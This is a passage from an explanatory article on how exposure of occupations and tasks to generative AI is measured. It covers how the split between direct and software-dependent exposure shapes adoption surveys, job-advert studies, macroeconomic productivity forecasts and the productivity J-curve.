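| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% |

The researchers suggest that clerical workers face standardised procedures, compliance rules and limits on the use of confidential data. They may also have weaker technical skills or less reason to experiment. Chief executives and security analysts have more freedom to decide how they work. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them. Most concern data access, rules and workflow, which are typical obstacles to indirect gains. Some estimates are also imprecise because the analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents.

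Estimates of AI use in customer service depend heavily on the source. Massenkoff and McCrory rank the occupation second for observed exposure, because its main tasks increasingly appear in traffic from software that connects directly to Claude, but only 30% of the representatives in the survey said they used generative AI. Both findings can be true if a company's system answers customers without involving a representative, or if representatives don't think of suggested replies as generative AI. AI can therefore be used often for a task even if few of the people employed to do that task use it.

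### Why fewer than half of workers use it in most occupations

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share reaches half in only 40% of occupations. Adoption reaches half for fewer than 3% of individual tasks, and the highest rate is 61%, for reading documents for technical information.

The share of an occupation's workers who use AI can be higher than the share who use it for any single task, because different workers use it for different tasks. If an occupation had three tasks, and half the workers used AI for each task, independently of whether they used it for the other two, 87.5% (1 − 0.5³) would use it for at least one.

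Workers who do the same task differ greatly in whether they use AI for it. Bick and colleagues found that the task explains only about 11% of the variation in use. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%. Accounting for which individual is doing the task raises it to 44%, because some people use AI for many of their tasks and others for hardly any.

In a simple model of AI adoption, a worker uses AI for a task if the gain outweighs the obstacles to adopting it. Those obstacles depend partly on the task, for example when it involves confidential records, and partly on the person. Someone who has learned to write good prompts for one task has less to learn for the next.

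The survey supports this idea. Among people using AI at work, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs. The longer-term users may have been keener from the start, so the researchers also looked at which tasks each person's job involved. Workers were more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks were ones that most people do with AI. The estimates imply that using AI for an extra 10% of one's other tasks raises the chance of using it for a given task by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. This assumes that keen users do not choose jobs with more AI-friendly tasks within a broad occupational group, which they might.

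If learning matters this much, people can go years without using AI for a directly exposed task, even though neither the software nor the organisation needs to change. Their employer may need to provide training and encouragement rather than a new system.

### Job adverts after ChatGPT

Employers may also respond to AI by changing whom they hire and what they ask new employees to do. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed about 9.4 million US job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. One language model extracted three to ten tasks from each advert, and another labelled each task E0, E1 or E2 based on the abilities of current tools. E2 included tasks that needed AI to be integrated into a workflow.

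On average, 28.2% of the work in a job advert was directly exposed and 22.9% was indirectly exposed. By contrast, in GPT-4's 2023 ratings of O\*NET tasks, the software-dependent class was three times as large as the directly exposed class. Better tools may explain some of the difference, but the raters, instructions and task descriptions also changed.

The average beta of the adverts fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards. Wang and colleagues grouped adverts by occupation, industry and seniority and compared the groups over time to find out how much of the change since 2021 came from hiring for different jobs and how much from rewriting the same jobs.

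An invented example shows the method. Suppose half of all adverts in 2021 are for analysts, with a beta of 0.6, and half are for nurses, with a beta of 0.2. The average is 0.40. Later, only 40% are for analysts, whose beta has fallen to 0.5, while the nurses' beta is unchanged. The average is now 0.32, and the change has three parts:

- changed hiring: (−0.1 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.2) = −0.04
- rewritten jobs: 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05
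- interaction of the two: (−0.1) × (−0.1) = +0.01.

From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, changed hiring accounted for 52% of the movement in the real data, rewritten jobs for 39.5%, and the interaction between the two for 8.5%. Each share is the absolute size of that part divided by the sum of the absolute sizes of all three. In the example, the shares would be 40%, 50% and 10%, even though the interaction slightly reduced the fall.

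The share for rewritten jobs is more interesting because a fixed occupational score cannot detect changes in the tasks within a job. It could reflect, for example, a firm that still hires analysts but no longer asks them to draft routine reports, though it does not show that AI now writes those reports. Alpha, beta and zeta changed similarly over time, so the results also do not show that employers dropped direct tasks before indirect ones.

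The study does not establish, or claim to establish, that AI caused the changes. It had no data on which firms used AI and no comparison group of firms without it. Employers may have rewritten adverts for other reasons, and an advert does not always describe what a new employee will do. The fall was also small and uneven, and average exposure partly recovered after 2023.

Rising interest rates are the main alternative explanation. Exposed jobs are common in finance, information and professional services, where higher rates can reduce hiring. Adverts for exposed occupations also began to fall before ChatGPT appeared. Among senior jobs, employers started moving away from the more exposed positions in the second quarter of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot have started that shift.

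Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis within each industry, which removes the effect of some industries shrinking faster than others. The contribution of rewritten jobs hardly changed, while the contribution of changed hiring shrank but did not disappear. This rules out a simple version of the interest-rate explanation. But higher rates can also change hiring within an industry, for example if a bank cancels an expansion and needs fewer analysts but just as many tellers. A stronger test would compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times and check whether their adverts changed only after adoption.

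## How the split enters estimates for firms and the whole economy

Exposure scores count tasks, but governments and investors want to know how much AI will add to output. To estimate this, economists multiply the share of exposed tasks by several other numbers. How they treat tasks that need added software can by itself triple a forecast. Some count these tasks in full, some count them in part, and some never separate them from direct tasks.

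### One formula and two answers

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu published a forecast called *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, applied the same formula with different inputs and got an answer ten times as large. Both forecasts are for total factor productivity over ten years:

gain = exposed share × share worth doing × cost saving × labour share.

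The first number is the exposed share, the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect. The second is the fraction of that share left after removing tasks for which AI would cost more than it saves. The third is the average saving in labour costs on the remaining tasks. The last is labour's share of production costs, which is used to convert the labour saving into a saving in total cost.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two forecasts side by side:

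| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% |
| Share worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Acemoglu's result, for example, is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066. Differences in the first two inputs explain most of the gap between this result and Aghion and Bunel's, and on their own make the latter about 6.5 times as large. They are also the two inputs that depend on how a forecaster treats indirect exposure.

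Both forecasts predate current systems. Their cost savings come from trials of tools from early 2023 or before, and neither accounts for agents that can do several steps of a job on their own. They also leave out any help AI gives to research, which Aghion and Bunel say could make their estimate a lower bound. The MIT Stone Center has since added three scenarios from 2026 by Anton Korinek and colleagues, with gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% by 2030. The highest equals 2.1 points a year, about thirty times Acemoglu's figure. Korinek and colleagues use a similar formula, in which the second input is the share of times people use AI when they do an affected task.

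### Where added software is hidden in the inputs

Aghion and Bunel trace an exposed share of 19.9% of GDP to Eloundou and colleagues, but do not divide it into direct and software-dependent tasks. This figure lies between the human raters' averages for alpha (15%) and beta (31%), although those are shares of tasks. Aghion and Bunel's own figure of 60% comes from a study that starts from human abilities instead of tasks and does not separate direct from software-dependent exposure. It is higher than the human raters' average for zeta (47%).

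The formula also applies a single cost saving to both classes. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of a 40% gain on a direct task, in the ChatGPT writing experiment, and a 14% gain on a software-dependent one, among customer support agents whose assistant was built into their software. Aghion and Bunel add a trial of a coding assistant and use a higher figure for customer support, where the gain had grown to about 25% after three months.

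These savings may also be too low because both 2024 forecasts treat the 40% time saving as a 40% productivity gain, as Filippucci, Gal and Schief point out in their *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*. A worker who needs 40% less time for a task can finish 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as many in an hour, a gain of 67%. Converting all the results from seven trials to output per hour raises the average gain from 37% to 57%. The three economists still assume only 30% in their own work, partly because gains in trials may not carry over to other settings.

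### The 23% that came from computer vision

The cost of complements should appear in the share of tasks worth doing with AI. Acemoglu's figure for that share, 23%, comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which studied computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* attributes the low figure to the "last mile" cost of adapting a system to each business's own work. Automating 80% of vision tasks is technically feasible, but with that cost included, automation is both feasible and worthwhile for only 23% of the tasks, measured by the wages paid for them.

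An invented example shows how such a cost can rule out a useful system. Suppose an insurer has 50 clerks who each cost $50,000 a year and spend 40% of their time on claims enquiries. A model connected to the claims files would save a quarter of that time, worth

50 × $50,000 × 0.4 × 0.25 = $250,000 a year.

If the connection costs $600,000 to build and $50,000 a year to maintain, it pays for itself in three years. An insurer with ten clerks would save $50,000 a year, which only covers the maintenance, so it would never recover the building cost. The time saved per enquiry is the same at both companies.

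The small insurer might still benefit if a vendor built one connection and sold it to hundreds of companies. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of computer vision, estimates that the work worth automating accounts for about 11% of pay for exposed work when each firm builds its own system, and a much higher share when the whole economy shares one. In the study's model, firms also choose how accurate the AI should be, so they can automate part of a task instead of all or none of it.

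The 23% therefore seems a reasonable starting point for work that needs a custom system, but a poor one for directly exposed tasks. A clerk who rewrites letters with a chatbot needs only a subscription and some practice, so applying 23% to such tasks deducts the cost of software they do not need. A forecaster who multiplies beta by 23% discounts for the same cost twice, because beta already halves the credit for software-dependent tasks to reflect the investment they require.

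Aghion and Bunel also object that generative AI may differ from computer vision, and that the 23% figure reflects costs at one moment, whereas the forecast covers ten years. Svanberg and colleagues modelled the effect of costs falling by 10%, 20% or 50% a year. Aghion and Bunel cite an estimate that computing costs have been falling by 22% a year, which would bring the worthwhile share to around 50% within a decade. If costs fell by 50% a year, the share would reach about 80%.

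But cheaper computing does not lower all last-mile costs at the same rate. If most of the insurer's $600,000 pays staff to clean records, agree on access and test the system, cheaper chips will barely change the bill. AI that writes and tests the software could reduce that bill much faster. Aghion and Bunel's 50% may be about right, but the decline in computing costs is weak support for it.

### One forecast with and without added software

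The table below shows how much the estimate depends on the split by keeping Acemoglu's cost saving and labour share and changing only which tasks count. The exposed shares are the human raters' averages from Eloundou and colleagues. The middle column applies the 23% to every exposed task. The last column applies it only to software-dependent tasks and assumes that people use AI for all the directly exposed ones.

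| Tasks counted | Gain over ten years, 23% of all exposed tasks worth doing | Gain over ten years, all direct tasks and 23% of the others worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only (15%) | 0.50% | 2.17% |
| Direct plus half of software-dependent (31%) | 1.03% | 2.70% |
| All exposed (47%) | 1.56% | 3.23% |

In the middle column, counting software-dependent tasks in full triples the forecast, so they account for two-thirds of the total. In the last column they add the same 1.06 points, but this is a third of the total. So whether the economy gains mainly from chatbots or from added software depends on the discount at least as much as on the exposure labels.

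The last column overstates the contribution of direct tasks, because people do not use AI for all of them even when it would be worthwhile. If people used AI for half of them, direct tasks would add 1.08 points, almost the same as software-dependent ones. None of these figures is a forecast, since shares of tasks are not shares of GDP and the time savings come from old tools. But they show that a forecaster can raise an estimate from 0.5% to 3.2% without changing any assumption about how much time AI saves.

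### How the OECD treats added software

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of this kind. Its economists calculate the gain separately for each sector of each country:

sector gain = gain per task × exposed share × increase in adoption.

Suppose AI raises productivity by 30% on exposed tasks, half of a sector's tasks are exposed, and the share of firms using AI rises by 40 percentage points. The sector's productivity then rises by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 6%. If additional software raises the exposed share to 75%, the gain becomes 9%.

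*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of the exposed share. "Baseline" exposure covers what language models could do in 2023, and "expanded capabilities" covers what they could do with additional software built on top. The baseline is broader than direct exposure because it is the median of the 2023 estimates. The median of alpha, beta and zeta is beta, which already includes half of the software-dependent tasks. Consistent with this, baseline exposure ranges from 20% of tasks in India to 40% in Luxembourg, above the 15% that human raters considered directly exposed.

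The OECD therefore has no scenario for an economy in which workers get chatbots and nobody builds anything else. Its three main scenarios also change two things at once:

| Scenario | Exposure | Adoption follows the path of | Extra growth in real income per person, OECD countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Baseline | Electricity | 0.03 to 0.4 points a year |
| Medium | Expanded | Computers and the internet | 0.1 to 0.95 points a year |
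| Fast | Expanded | Mobile phones | 0.2 to 1.2 points a year |

The medium scenario assumes both more software and faster adoption than the slow one, so the published ranges allow only a rough estimate of how much each contributes. In Luxembourg, the added software raises the exposed share from about 40 to 60%, which multiplies the gain by 1.5. At the top of the range, the projected gain rises from 0.4 to 0.95 points, a factor of nearly 2.4, so faster adoption would account for the remaining factor of about 1.6. Pairing the two changes is defensible, since firms may adopt AI faster when more software is available.

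The OECD's forecast depends as much on its definition of adoption as on its exposure scores. Filippucci and colleagues count only firms that use AI intensively in core business functions, such as producing goods or providing services. By that standard, about 3% of European firms used AI in 2024, compared with 14% that used it for any purpose. An earlier brief by much the same team, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, gives occasionally drafting an e-mail as an example of use that does not count. The insurance clerk's letters would therefore be exposed but add nothing to the forecast until the company had built AI into its main business. The formula largely leaves out the gains that workers can get on their own, even though it includes the tasks that produce them.

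Added software may also matter because it extends AI to more of the economy. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) concluded that large gains would require AI to spread quickly across many kinds of activity, for example by working with other digital tools. If only finance, computing and professional services become more productive, their prices fall and customers eventually want little more of what they sell. Spending then shifts to sectors that AI has hardly changed, and these hold back overall growth. The paper's main estimates for the United States range from 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year.

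### Carrying the three scores over to firms

An investor comparing two companies needs to know how exposed each company's workforce is. Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues (2025), in *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms*, combined the occupation scores with data on how many people each firm employs in each occupation. A firm's score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by the number of employees. If 60% of an insurer's staff are clerks with an alpha of 0.20 and 40% are adjusters with an alpha of 0.10, the firm's alpha is

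0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16.

The sample covers 7,894 companies listed on US stock markets. For the average firm, alpha is 17%, beta 47% and zeta 77%. The direct share is close to the average for all US tasks, but the share that includes software is much higher, possibly because listed companies employ a larger proportion of office staff than the economy as a whole. Firms with more technology workers and more employees with AI skills tend to score higher.

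Labaschin and colleagues find that exposure differs more between the three scores than between firms on any one score. They infer that integrating language models into company systems may bring significant productivity gains. An investor who wants to know how exposed a company is should therefore ask how much software it will build or buy before comparing its workforce with a competitor's.

However, the result is weak evidence of actual gains. Zeta can never be lower than alpha, and the 60-point gap between the two averages is the share of tasks that raters thought software could speed up. Firms also differ less than occupations do, because a large company employs people in many occupations and their high and low scores partly cancel out. The study therefore shows that much depends on the software class, but not that firms that build the software will earn more. The scores also give two insurers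 with the same staff the same exposure, even if one has searchable claims files and the other keeps its files on paper.

### The productivity J-curve

None of these calculations includes the time firms spend building complements before they benefit. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021 how this can distort productivity statistics. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology use labour and money to retrain staff, redesign processes and reorganise departments. This work has lasting value, but statisticians mostly do not count it as output. Measured productivity therefore falls, or grows too slowly, while firms are investing. Later the new processes raise output and measured productivity rises sharply, so a graph of it over time looks roughly like a J.

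In an invented example, a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign how the company handles claims. Each year of redesign raises everyone's productivity by 8 percent of its starting level, beginning the following year. The last column values each year of redesign at ten units, the amount ten employees produced in year 0.

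| Year | Employees on usual work | Employees on redesign | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 97.2 | 107.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 116 | 116 |

Official figures would show productivity falling by 10% in the first year, although the company was producing as much value as before. In the third year they would show a rise of 19%, while the fuller measure would rise by only 8%. A full calculation would also treat the finished redesign as capital, which would make the later gain in total factor productivity even smaller.

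The J-curve applies much more to indirect exposure than to direct exposure. A clerk who starts using a chatbot needs only a few hours of practice, so there is almost no hidden investment and there should be almost no dip in measured productivity. National accounts count purchased software as investment but largely miss new procedures and retraining. Among indirectly exposed tasks, one that needs only a commercial add-on should therefore distort the productivity figures less than one that needs three departments to reorganise.

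### Is there a J-curve for AI?

The closest evidence for firms comes from American factories that adopted industrial AI before ChatGPT was released. These factories became less productive at first and did better later. The evidence for generative AI is indirect. Filippucci and colleagues cite a 2025 report that many firms experiment with AI but few get beyond pilot projects. They think gains may be modest while firms redesign their processes and accelerate afterwards, but they do not model this path. Their annual figures are ten-year averages, so a weak first few years would not contradict them.

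*AI Productivity and Labor* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) uses the J-curve to argue against drawing conclusions from a few years of national data. It separately mentions that national accounts can miss AI benefits that come as better quality or saved time. That would hide some gains from plain chatbots too, even where firms had made no investments.

Weak productivity figures may also have a simpler cause. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that a programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review the code. If such a bottleneck is the cause, the gain has not happened, and firms will stay where they are until somebody removes the bottleneck. Firms on a J-curve, by contrast, have gains hidden in unmeasured investment and will recover once they finish investing.

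The main objection to the J-curve is that it can excuse any disappointing figure. Its supporters can read a rise in productivity as AI working and a fall as firms investing. The theory also fits almost any delay, because its supporters can choose when to start counting. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. They count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that AI's effect should arrive within a few years of 2024. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would move that date to the early 2050s.

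Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI should add about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the decade from 2024 if it matches the computer boom in the United States, and 1.3 points if it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s. Unchanged productivity growth through 2034 would count against both comparisons.

Hidden investment can lower measured productivity growth only while it is increasing, which also limits how much slow growth it can explain. In the example, measured output in the first year is ten units too low because ten employees in every hundred are working on the redesign. If the same number kept doing so every year, measured productivity would stay too low, but its growth would no longer be affected. To hide half a point of growth a year for four years, firms would have to move about 2% of their labour into unmeasured complements over that time. Researchers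 could look for a shift that large in surveys of firms. In the survey mentioned earlier, most firms had done little beyond buying subscriptions, which gives some reason to doubt that the typical firm has made such a shift.

A useful J-curve forecast would therefore state how much firms are investing, in which sectors, and when the figures should recover. It should also predict that the firms investing most in complements will dip first and gain most afterwards. A J-curve cannot explain a lack of gains on directly exposed tasks, because those tasks need little investment. If the clerk's letters still take as long a year after the chatbot arrives, the clerk may not be using it, or it may not help, but an unfinished reorganisation is not the cause.
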